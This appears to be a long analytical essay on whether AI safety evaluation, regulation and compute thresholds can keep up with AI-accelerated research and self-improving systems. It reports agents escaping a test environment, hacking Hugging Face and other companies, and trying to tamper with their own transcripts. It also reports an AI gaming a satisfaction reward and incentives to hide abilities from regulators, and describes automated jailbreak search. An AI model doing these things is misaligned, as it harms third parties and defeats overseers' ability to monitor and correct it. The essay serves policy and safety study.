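The figure of 2.8 also assumes that evaluators can start on every new system at once, which in this example takes three teams. A single team that always evaluated the newest system would finish one evaluation every 2.5 months. Just before each result arrived, the last completed evaluation would describe a system five months old, and capability would have grown by a factor of 7.6 since then. If the team evaluated every generation in order, it would fall further behind each month. After a year it would have finished the original system and three successors, and the newest system would be nine generations ahead and 38 times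 as capable as the last one evaluated. More evaluators could clear the backlog, but the 2.5-month delay would remain unless they also made each evaluation faster.

METR assessed Anthropic while the company's research was under way. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report, published the same week, as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold.

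A gate limits the unchecked gain only if something also limits the size of a generation. In the example, a developer would have a strong incentive to do three months of work between evaluations instead of one, because its gain over a year would rise from 3.4 times to 11. But each new system would be 3.4 times as capable as the last one evaluated, compared with 2.8 times without any gate. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would also leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If generation time can't shrink as fast as research speeds up, such jumps could happen without anyone trying to do fewer evaluations.

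### Better scaffolds for the same model

Safety evaluations triggered only by new training runs would miss improvements that don't need one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, showing it worked examples, and putting it in a better scaffold. They estimated that, to reach the same scores without these techniques, the original model would have needed more than five times as much training compute in most cases, and more than twenty times as much in some. Any extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original run.

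One example is Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of maths and factual knowledge. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 28 months. But Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, and a gain on one test often doesn't carry over to others. For example, a calculator won't help a model write better essays. They expected researchers to keep finding and combining such improvements, and suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

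Automated search now finds some of these improvements, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent writes each new scaffold after consulting the code, scores and detailed records of every earlier one. *HarnessFlow* (November 2026) describes a search that raised average scores on six benchmarks by 10.9 percentage points over a plain scaffold and by about four points over Meta-Harness.

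A model can also gain from a scaffold that a different model writes. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini improved its score by 0.17 to 0.22 when it built a scaffold for itself, and that stronger models built better ones for it. A safety evaluation of an older model could therefore go out of date when a stronger model appears, even if nobody has changed the older model's weights.

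The evidence on how much scaffolds matter is mixed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three ready-made scaffolds on 50 tasks with each of two models. Success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences could have been chance, although one scaffold could use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), like Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, raises doubts about whether reported gains carry over to new tasks or exceed those from running the model several times on the same budget. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change to a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that also helped in environments other than the one that prompted it, though the agent used more tokens.

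For safety evaluators, it matters whether a new scaffold adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares how often the old and new scaffolds solve a task at least once in several attempts. If the old scaffold eventually matches the new one as attempts increase, the model already had the ability, and evaluators could have found it beforehand by running more attempts. Otherwise, testing the old scaffold for longer wouldn't have helped.

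Scaffold search probably can't widen the gap forever. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) hypothesizes in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that an unchanged model sets an eventual ceiling but doesn't guarantee steady behaviour on the way there, so audits should track changes to the scaffold too. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. Some existing data fit the idea of a ceiling. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the 30 agents based on one family of models failed, so adding more agents of the same kind would have helped little with those tasks.

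### Models at work before release

Checks that apply only at public release come too late for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal versions of a model often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some internal versions can change experimental code and launch training runs. The version that helps build the next model may therefore be the least restricted one.

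Outsiders had so little information that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) could only speculate that companies assess internal systems less thoroughly than released ones. More direct evidence is now available. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan is also an outsider, but the companies' own accounts confirm that they have run models with important safeguards off.

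The best-known case involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking ability. Instead they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's models, also tested without the monitoring used on public versions, hacked three companies. Holding a model back until its evaluation ends would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during the evaluations.

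Internal systems can also change continuously, with no obvious moment for a new check. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day in February. If each day's changes made the system 1% more capable, it would be about 2.5 times as capable after three months, though no single change would look important. As of January 2026, laws in California and New York required large developers to submit confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter, but developers could decide which changes to a model needed reporting in between. On the 3.6-month trend, capability grows by a factor of about 1.8 in a quarter, and at ten times that pace it would grow by a factor of about 320.

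Some of the strongest models may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Those models could keep doing research without ever going through release checks. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

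Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases alone wouldn't slow internal use.

### Search already measures what it improves

One objection is that a search can't outpace measurement, because it has to score every candidate. According to *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), testing complete agents is so expensive that a search over scaffolds gets far fewer steps than one over single prompts. Measuring candidates therefore slows the search and also keeps its developer informed.

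This is a good reply to the fear that the ability being searched for could rise unnoticed. The developer sees the score immediately and can start a safety evaluation as soon as it jumps. In the earlier example without a gate, if evaluators would otherwise have heard about each new system a month late, an immediate alert would cut the total lag from 3.5 months to 2.5 and the gap from 4.1 times to 2.8.

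Evaluators can't tell from a higher score alone whether a system is safe. For example, a scaffold selected for fixing software may also be better at breaking into it. An early alert lets evaluators start sooner but doesn't shorten their work.

The gap could also be smaller on messy real-world work, where Naam finds slower progress than METR's trend predicts. If ability on such work doubled only every seven months, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 during an eleven-week evaluation. This is reassuring for long, messy projects, but less so for hacking, where an agent can often check whether its attack worked.

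### Could safety work speed up as much?

AI that speeds up research could also speed up safety evaluation. If both went ten times as fast, an evaluation that now takes eleven weeks would take about eight days, and the growth it missed would stay at 1.6 times. Partial automation would also help. If AI did half of the evaluation work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their current speed, the missed growth would fall from 130 times to about 15. If AI did 90% of the work, it would fall to about 2.5.

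There is some evidence that AI could speed up safety work too. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that outperformed human experts on a problem in AI safety research. They also expect that attacks and defences could speed up together in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. They are less hopeful about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

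Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests, AI has so far been less useful for the parts of evaluation that need judgement, such as designing new evaluations. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators used AI tools to go through the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Better models may do this work well, but establishing that they are reliable also takes time.

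Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up the creation of risks more than it speeds up efforts to reduce them, partly because companies and society also need time to deliberate. If progress were ten times faster than today and people took one week to read the results and decide what to do, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that week, even if AI did everything else instantly. It now grows that much over the whole eleven weeks.

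## Could a single team get there first?

A small team with a new method could in theory build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone thought to test its system. That would take a discovery nobody is known to have made. More plausibly, a leading company could pull away from its rivals as its models speed up its research, although current leads look like a few months at most. Existing laws cover the leading companies but probably wouldn't cover the small team.

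### A brain in a box in a basement

In the small-team scenario, a few people with little computing power build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky and others often discussed this a decade or two ago, but most safety researchers now consider it extremely unlikely. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version that doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

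Byrnes expects that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, whatever training or scaffolds developers add. People can do that, so some learning algorithm can, and Byrnes thinks its core is fairly simple. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across the brain's surface. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with that design invented farming and rockets.

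Byrnes guesses that if somebody found this algorithm, training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training compute is about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which a single H100 chip could do in about ten weeks, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

He also expects that perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a system that looks irrelevant from superintelligence. *AI 2027* has millions of person-years for the same step. A language model gets useful abilities early by imitating human text, then needs a great deal of work to go further. Byrnes's system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard,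 but getting it far beyond that takes little extra work. Most of the research would therefore happen while the system still looked irrelevant.

This would be close to a worst case for safety evaluation. Byrnes thinks the change would take two years at most and could happen within a single training run. The developers might never use a weaker version, even internally, so evaluators would have no earlier model to practise on. The system would also keep learning after a test, so it might fail a task one week and succeed the next.

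### Would somebody have found it already?

If Christiano is right that progress is smooth, somebody should find a weaker version of such a valuable method first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, which people could have added many years earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. The proof found with Claude in 2026 fits his point that an answer within reach can go unfound for a long time. But a leading company's language model helped find it, and Byrnes had expected such models to remain research tools in the same class as a search engine.

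In reply to the point about weaker versions, Byrnes argues that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck, something that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that would be. Compute is one candidate. If the next big idea helps most in large training runs, as the transformer did, the companies with the most chips will gain most from it. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that such patterns come from language models' reliance on data and compute and wouldn't apply to a brain-like system, though nobody can test this until somebody builds one.

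One critic who replied to the post put the chance of a narrow version of this scenario at about 3%. In that version, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

Even if Byrnes is right about how little research is needed, a small team wouldn't necessarily get there first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to do the work of about 20 million researchers once its models are good enough. That workforce would do 30 person-years of thinking in less than a minute, although the experiments would take longer. A small team would have to find the idea before such models exist, or keep it secret from the companies that have them.

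### Recursive Superintelligence and its first model

Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to get ahead with a new method. It came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Google's venture capital arm, GV, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part.

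Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, leads the company with Tim Rocktäschel, who ran research on open-endedness and self-improvement at Google DeepMind. The co-founders include Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019. NDTV also lists the AI researcher Peter Norvig as part of the team. The company calls AI that improves itself through open-ended search the "fastest path to superintelligence". It plans to automate AI research first, then other sciences.

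The company had published no technical results when it launched. In mid-October, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注*, 2026) reported that the company still had nothing outsiders could verify, and that no firm had yet got a full self-improvement loop working.

A week later, Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's account of how it was made. A small team of people and AI agents built Flint from scratch in under four months, using an automated search system called the Eureka Machine. The system worked on Flint's data, training recipe and structure, and compressed its output layer more than developers usually do. Socher said work of this kind made Flint 71% smaller with almost no loss of quality. The system's custom code also made Flint 55%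 faster on one of Nvidia's machines.

Size and speed are easy to score, so these results resemble what AlphaEvolve and NVIDIA's agent had already done. Recursive's search was new in covering more of the development process, but Flint doesn't show that the loop compounds. To show that, a Eureka Machine running on Flint, or on something else it had built, would have to make larger improvements than the original did. In the talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) himself distinguished research systems that truly improve themselves from short runs that optimise a small model.

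Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, doubts that today's models can improve themselves without human help. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes him as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". If an AI system can't tell whether its new idea is good, an open-ended search may stall after the first round. Yang said this in June, and METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up research a good deal even while people still do much of the checking.

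### Clune's reasons for building it

Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, says he has lost sleep over the question and takes the dangers of superintelligence extremely seriously. He gives three reasons for going ahead. He thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, will probably outweigh the harm. He believes somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those who do. And he thinks open-ended search can make AI safer.

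The last reason is the easiest to check, because Clune and his colleagues have already used automated search to discover surprising abilities and failures in leading models. Safety evaluators need to find these, among other things, so the same methods could help them keep pace, whoever builds the most capable system.

The argument from inevitability is weaker. Even if self-improving AI is bound to arrive, its date isn't fixed, and another well-funded team could bring it forward or push rivals to hurry. In July, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. On those odds, even a year's delay could give evaluators useful extra time. Recursive therefore makes things safer only if its safety work helps more than its extra speed hurts. Clune promises that the company will put safety first and do more safety work as the technology grows more powerful,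 but he names no test that a system must pass and no result that would make the company stop.

Socher is less worried. At a conference in December, he argued that people keep control because they set the rewards and environments in which the AI improves, and that a company would switch off a badly misaligned system because it would be bad for business (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*). But he also described a case in which people set the reward and the AI exploited it. The AI was told to raise customer satisfaction scores, and the quickest way was to create a million bots that gave top marks. When only real customers counted, it offered them $1,000 gift certificates. Lichtenberg points out that the business argument also assumes the company can still turn the system off.

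### What $650 million buys

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, it spends as much as Recursive's entire funding every five days.

A rough estimate of chip numbers gives a similar result. OpenAI spent about a third as much in 2025, and its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents, so each cost about $16,000 for the year. If Recursive spent all its money on compute at that price, it would have about 40,000 H100-equivalents for one year. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used around half of its compute for research and training. Its research compute was more than 20 times what Recursive could afford, even before OpenAI increased its spending in 2026.

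One large training run is much more affordable. At the same price and chip speed as before, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $130 million, a fifth of Recursive's funding. The company could therefore pay for a run as large as those behind many current Claude models, but not for nearly as many experiments to work out how to do it. A start-up's best chance is a method that needs far fewer experiments or gets much more out of each.

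### How far ahead could a leading company get?

A leading company could extend its lead without a new kind of algorithm. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly when developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and rarely through "eureka" moments. AI that does this routine work faster would give its owner a growing advantage, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

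Anthropic's models may also be getting better at choosing research directions. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, five months later, the figure was 64%. The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. But the improvement matters to whether one team could get ahead, because the company can use its newest model for research before anyone else can.

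Anthropic's current lead seems to be a few months at most. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores for Anthropic's internal models had risen by 10.5 points since August, so its 9.9-point lead over OpenAI's public model equals about three months of progress. The real lead is probably smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, and because OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model with no score on this index.

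Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Suppose, in the growth model, that two companies follow the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, and one reaches full automation four months before the other. When the second company does so, the first has software about 1.8 times as good. Sixteen months after the leader reaches full automation, its software is about ten times as good as the rival's, and a little over a month later it is about 25 times as good, although the rival is still only four months behind. If each doubling instead takes 21% longer than the one before, as at the low end of the estimates, the leader's software is only about 1.5 times as good after 16 months. Whether a short lead becomes decisive therefore depends largely on whether r is above 1.

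Secrecy would make a lead last longer. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest the company thinks some of its advantage comes from ideas rivals could copy. Larger steps between releases have a similar effect, because rivals can't study models a company never releases. Both also leave outside evaluators with less to examine.

### What wears a lead away

Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Recursive's team includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Uber. 虎嗅网 reports that David Silver, a central figure in building DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for a self-improvement start-up, and that Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, co-founded another that raised $1 billion. By its count, start-ups in this field raised over $3 billion in six months. Each of them could get there first, but each also adds competition for the others.

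Rivals also learn from published papers and released models. In May 2026 the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. At the current pace, the time horizon doubles about once in that time. But the four-month gap compares only public models. If the leading company keeps its best system private for three months before releasing it, open models are seven months behind that system, and its time horizon is more than three times as long as theirs.

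No company has a large lead in compute either. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 10% more than Google DeepMind by Epoch AI's central estimates, and the uncertainty was larger than the difference. Anthropic had about a third less than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Rivals could therefore rent more if they had the money.

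On current evidence, a leading company can expect to stay ahead for months rather than years unless progress accelerates sharply. A thorough evaluation takes about as long, so a company with a three-month lead would use up most of it by stopping for an eleven-week assessment like METR's. In Byrnes's scenario, a careful group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could use its lead for testing, but he thinks this would slow takeoff by months at best.

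### Which teams the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. California also reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how to assess and reduce that risk.

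Flint is almost certainly below all these thresholds. It uses only 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters for each token, so training takes about 1.5 × 10^10 operations per token. To reach even 10^25 operations, Recursive would have had to train it on nearly 700 trillion tokens, many times more than developers normally use. Unless the company has privately trained something far larger, no one is responsible under these laws for checking its work.

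Socher hopes that releasing Flint openly will calm people's fears by letting them see what it does. Outsiders can test Flint, but the released weights are only the product. The Eureka Machine, the system that could improve itself, stays inside the company.

A new Californian bill, SB 27, would not cover Recursive at its present size either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support it and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Recursive has raised only $650 million in total.

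### When leading models fall below the threshold

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models also take the most compute to train. Kaplan (2026) cast doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning and other post-training. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run.

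The state laws may still cover Anthropic, because a developer qualifies if even one of its models is above the 10^26 threshold, and the largest Claude models may be. But duties that apply only to models above the threshold could miss models below it that are nearly as capable, or that are more capable than last year's largest. A future leading developer that never trained a model above the threshold could avoid the laws altogether.

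backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, because only monitored clusters would be big enough to use them. If dangerous systems need less compute, a secret project becomes easier to run. In a reply, the user Vladimir_Nesov guessed that matching the first version of Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with this year's better methods. A project of that size is hard to hide, but that would change as training became more efficient.

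Anthropic has asked since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He compared that threshold with the roughly 10^27 operations he associated with leading models, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that many leading models take far less. Adding a revenue or spending test, as SB 53 and SB 27 do, addresses the concern about small developers but also exempts a small team that finds something important.

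A lower threshold would also go out of date quickly. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. And no practical threshold would help if Byrnes is right. The system he describes would need about 4,000 times less compute than even the lower figure, and he expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train one once the method was known.

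## What could keep evaluation in step?

Evaluation could keep up if evaluators worked faster or developers waited for them. AI is already good at finding failures of known kinds, but METR's latest test suggests that it can't yet design useful evaluations. Most proposals for slowing development depend on measuring capability or risk more precisely than anyone now can. Slowing down also makes AI safer only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

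### Search that looks for failures

An automated search can find a model's weaknesses if its scorer rewards failures. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, looks for prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers. It keeps its best prompts in a grid, with kinds of harm (such as fraud) along one side and styles of attack (such as role play) along the other. In each round, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit one cell of the grid, and the target model answers the new prompt. Another language model compares this answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced, and the search stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in that cell.

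The grid forces the search to find different kinds of prompts. A search for the single most effective prompt might return a hundred versions of one trick, and fixing that trick would leave other tricks working. Samvelyan and colleagues found hundreds of effective prompts, with success rates above 90% against every model they tested. Training a model on such prompts made it safer without making it less helpful.

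People still choose the rows and columns, so the grid has no cell for a danger that nobody has thought of. Automated Capability Discovery (Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, 2025) doesn't fix the categories in advance. One model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for another, along with a way to score the answers. Tasks that look new and interesting go into an archive, which the scientist uses to invent more. The method generated thousands of tasks in dozens of broad areas, and people mostly agreed with its scores.

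Both methods could shorten slow parts of safety evaluation, such as writing tasks and noticing unexpected abilities. They work best when one example is enough to prove that a problem exists. For instance, a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of a model proves that its safeguards can fail. An empty cell is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the search may not have been strong enough to find one.

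If research went ten times as fast, evaluators would need AI to do at least nine-tenths of their work to keep up. That would have to include much of the work of deciding what to test and what the results mean.

### Models as designers of evaluations

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in the November 2026 test by Kinniment and colleagues, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. This result doesn't show how close the best designs came to being useful. The study also covered only public models, and the companies' unreleased models may do better.

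Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a good safety evaluation gives results that match how a model later behaves in real use, and checking this can take months. Capabilities research has many more quick measures of success, such as benchmark results and training speed, so AI will probably speed up capabilities research before safety research.

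The difference may not be large everywhere. AI systems have already beaten human experts on one problem in safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks current models let safety researchers achieve much more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator can rely on.

AI evaluators also need to be trustworthy. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. If agents succeed, an AI evaluator that reads the transcripts will judge a false record. People may be less able to step in by then, because if they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and may lose the expertise to fix them.

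### Proposals for slowing down

If evaluation can't speed up enough, developers can wait for it to catch up. Waiting limits the gap between capability and evaluation as long as something also limits how much more capable each new system can be than the last. The table compares several proposals, some of which companies have already adopted as policy. The last two come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and the percentages are the group's examples.

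| Proposal | What somebody has to measure | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Twice the fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic, with outside review by METR |
| OpenAI's threshold for critical self-improvement | Time taken by a generational advance | A fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | OpenAI |
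| Outside evaluation before internal deployment | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | A new system that staff want to use | Accredited auditors or a government body |
| Limit on capability gained per period | Growth in capability | A gain above the allowance | Regulators, with tools still to be built |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence | Ability compared with people, partly through perplexity | Reaching an agreed limit | AI companies, under shared standards |
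| Minimum shares of compute | How a company uses its chips | Under 70% for customers or 25% for published safety research | Somebody able to classify the computing |
| Cap on existential risk | Chance of catastrophe per month | More than 1% for one company | Third-party assessors |

Compute is the easiest of these to observe, but it is only loosely related to danger. The cap on existential risk limits danger directly, but danger is much harder to measure.

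### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, whereas Anthropic said in early November only that it might do so imminently. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup can't settle the dispute, because its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the odds that the true figure is above 2 are close to even.

When such a threshold takes effect depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose the interval keeps the same relative width as the estimate rises. If Anthropic must act once the interval includes a factor of 2, the threshold takes effect at an estimate of about 1.4. If it can wait until the whole interval is above 2, the estimate has to reach about 2.5. If a policy specifies only the number 2, whoever applies it must choose between these two rules.

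The estimate can also change faster than an evaluation can finish. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more. Another card, for a Haiku model, estimated it at about 1.7. The latest rise, to 1.9, came from adding recent internal models to the data. Outsiders can do this only if the company shares the scores.

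Anthropic controls most of the other evidence too, since it redacted much of what METR relied on. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let somebody check the evidence without Anthropic's consent, and legislators could see the redacted parts without passing them on to rivals.

OpenAI's trigger is much higher. Progress has to run at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If that means three months, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it has to stop. The wait prevents a false alarm from a single unusually good model, but it uses up time when evaluators most need it.

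Another weakness of thresholds based on pace is that nobody can measure an acceleration until it has begun. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson instead asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configuration could apply from the first day. For example, a search that tunes a scaffold around a fixed model might need only ordinary checks, while one that trains its own successor without human approval might need far stricter ones. The difficulty is that companies move gradually from the first to the second, as staff approve fewer decisions.

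### Outside checks before internal use

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider checks that start inside the companies. Their paper has unusually broad backing, since its authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and prominent academics who warn about AI risk.

The proposals start with reporting, because current laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify what companies must report. Companies would tell governments and auditors what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, which would help detect an intelligence explosion as it begins. They would also report how they divide spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Finally,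 companies would report incidents, how they decide to widen internal deployment, and how staff oversee AI systems that influence important research decisions.

Reports show a regulator what is happening but don't stop anything. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require independent evaluation before internal deployment. This would cover internal use before release, which checks at public release miss, but it would take a lot of time. If each new generation took a month to build, a three-week outside test would cut the number completed in a year from twelve to about seven. A company would have a strong incentive to press for shorter tests or to call a new system a minor update.

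Another option is to station outside inspectors at the company. Chan and colleagues cite as models the American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the federal agency that supervises national banks. A resident inspector could follow a system that changes every day, while a tester who visits for three weeks can't. But close contact can make inspectors too sympathetic to the company, and a company with valuable secrets may resist letting them in.

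Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass a meaningful level of ability at it. This would track the danger more closely than a threshold based on training compute, but it requires good tests of research ability, and many existing tests are close to saturation.

They also suggest running some evaluations on networks with no outside connection and working with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Isolation would have made the Hugging Face break-in much harder. If a regulator could pause a single workload, it could stop a risky search without shutting down services that customers depend on.

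### A limit on growth

Chan and colleagues also propose considering limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, which would address the gap directly. For example, a hypothetical rule might let a company's best time horizon no more than double in a calendar quarter. At today's pace, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in a quarter, so the rule would change nothing yet. At ten times that pace, it would cut a quarter's growth from about 320-fold to twofold.

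A limit of one doubling per calendar quarter would let a company double its models' time horizon on 31 March and again on 1 April, a fourfold increase overnight. Applying the limit to any three-month period would prevent this.

Measurement is a harder problem, because a limit on growth needs a measure that is both precise and hard to manipulate. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 covered an elevenfold range, so a regulator could rarely prove that a company had broken a twofold limit. Companies would also have a reason to score badly. They now choose scaffolds and prompts that make their models look capable, but under this rule they would gain by leaving abilities hidden until the next period.

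### Can perplexity do the job?

Pachocki has proposed a measure that is at least precise. He wants industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is

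exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Calculating it takes little compute, and it can still measure improvement after a model answers every question correctly. Testers can also use text written that morning, which no model has seen in training. The proposed limits would be based only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

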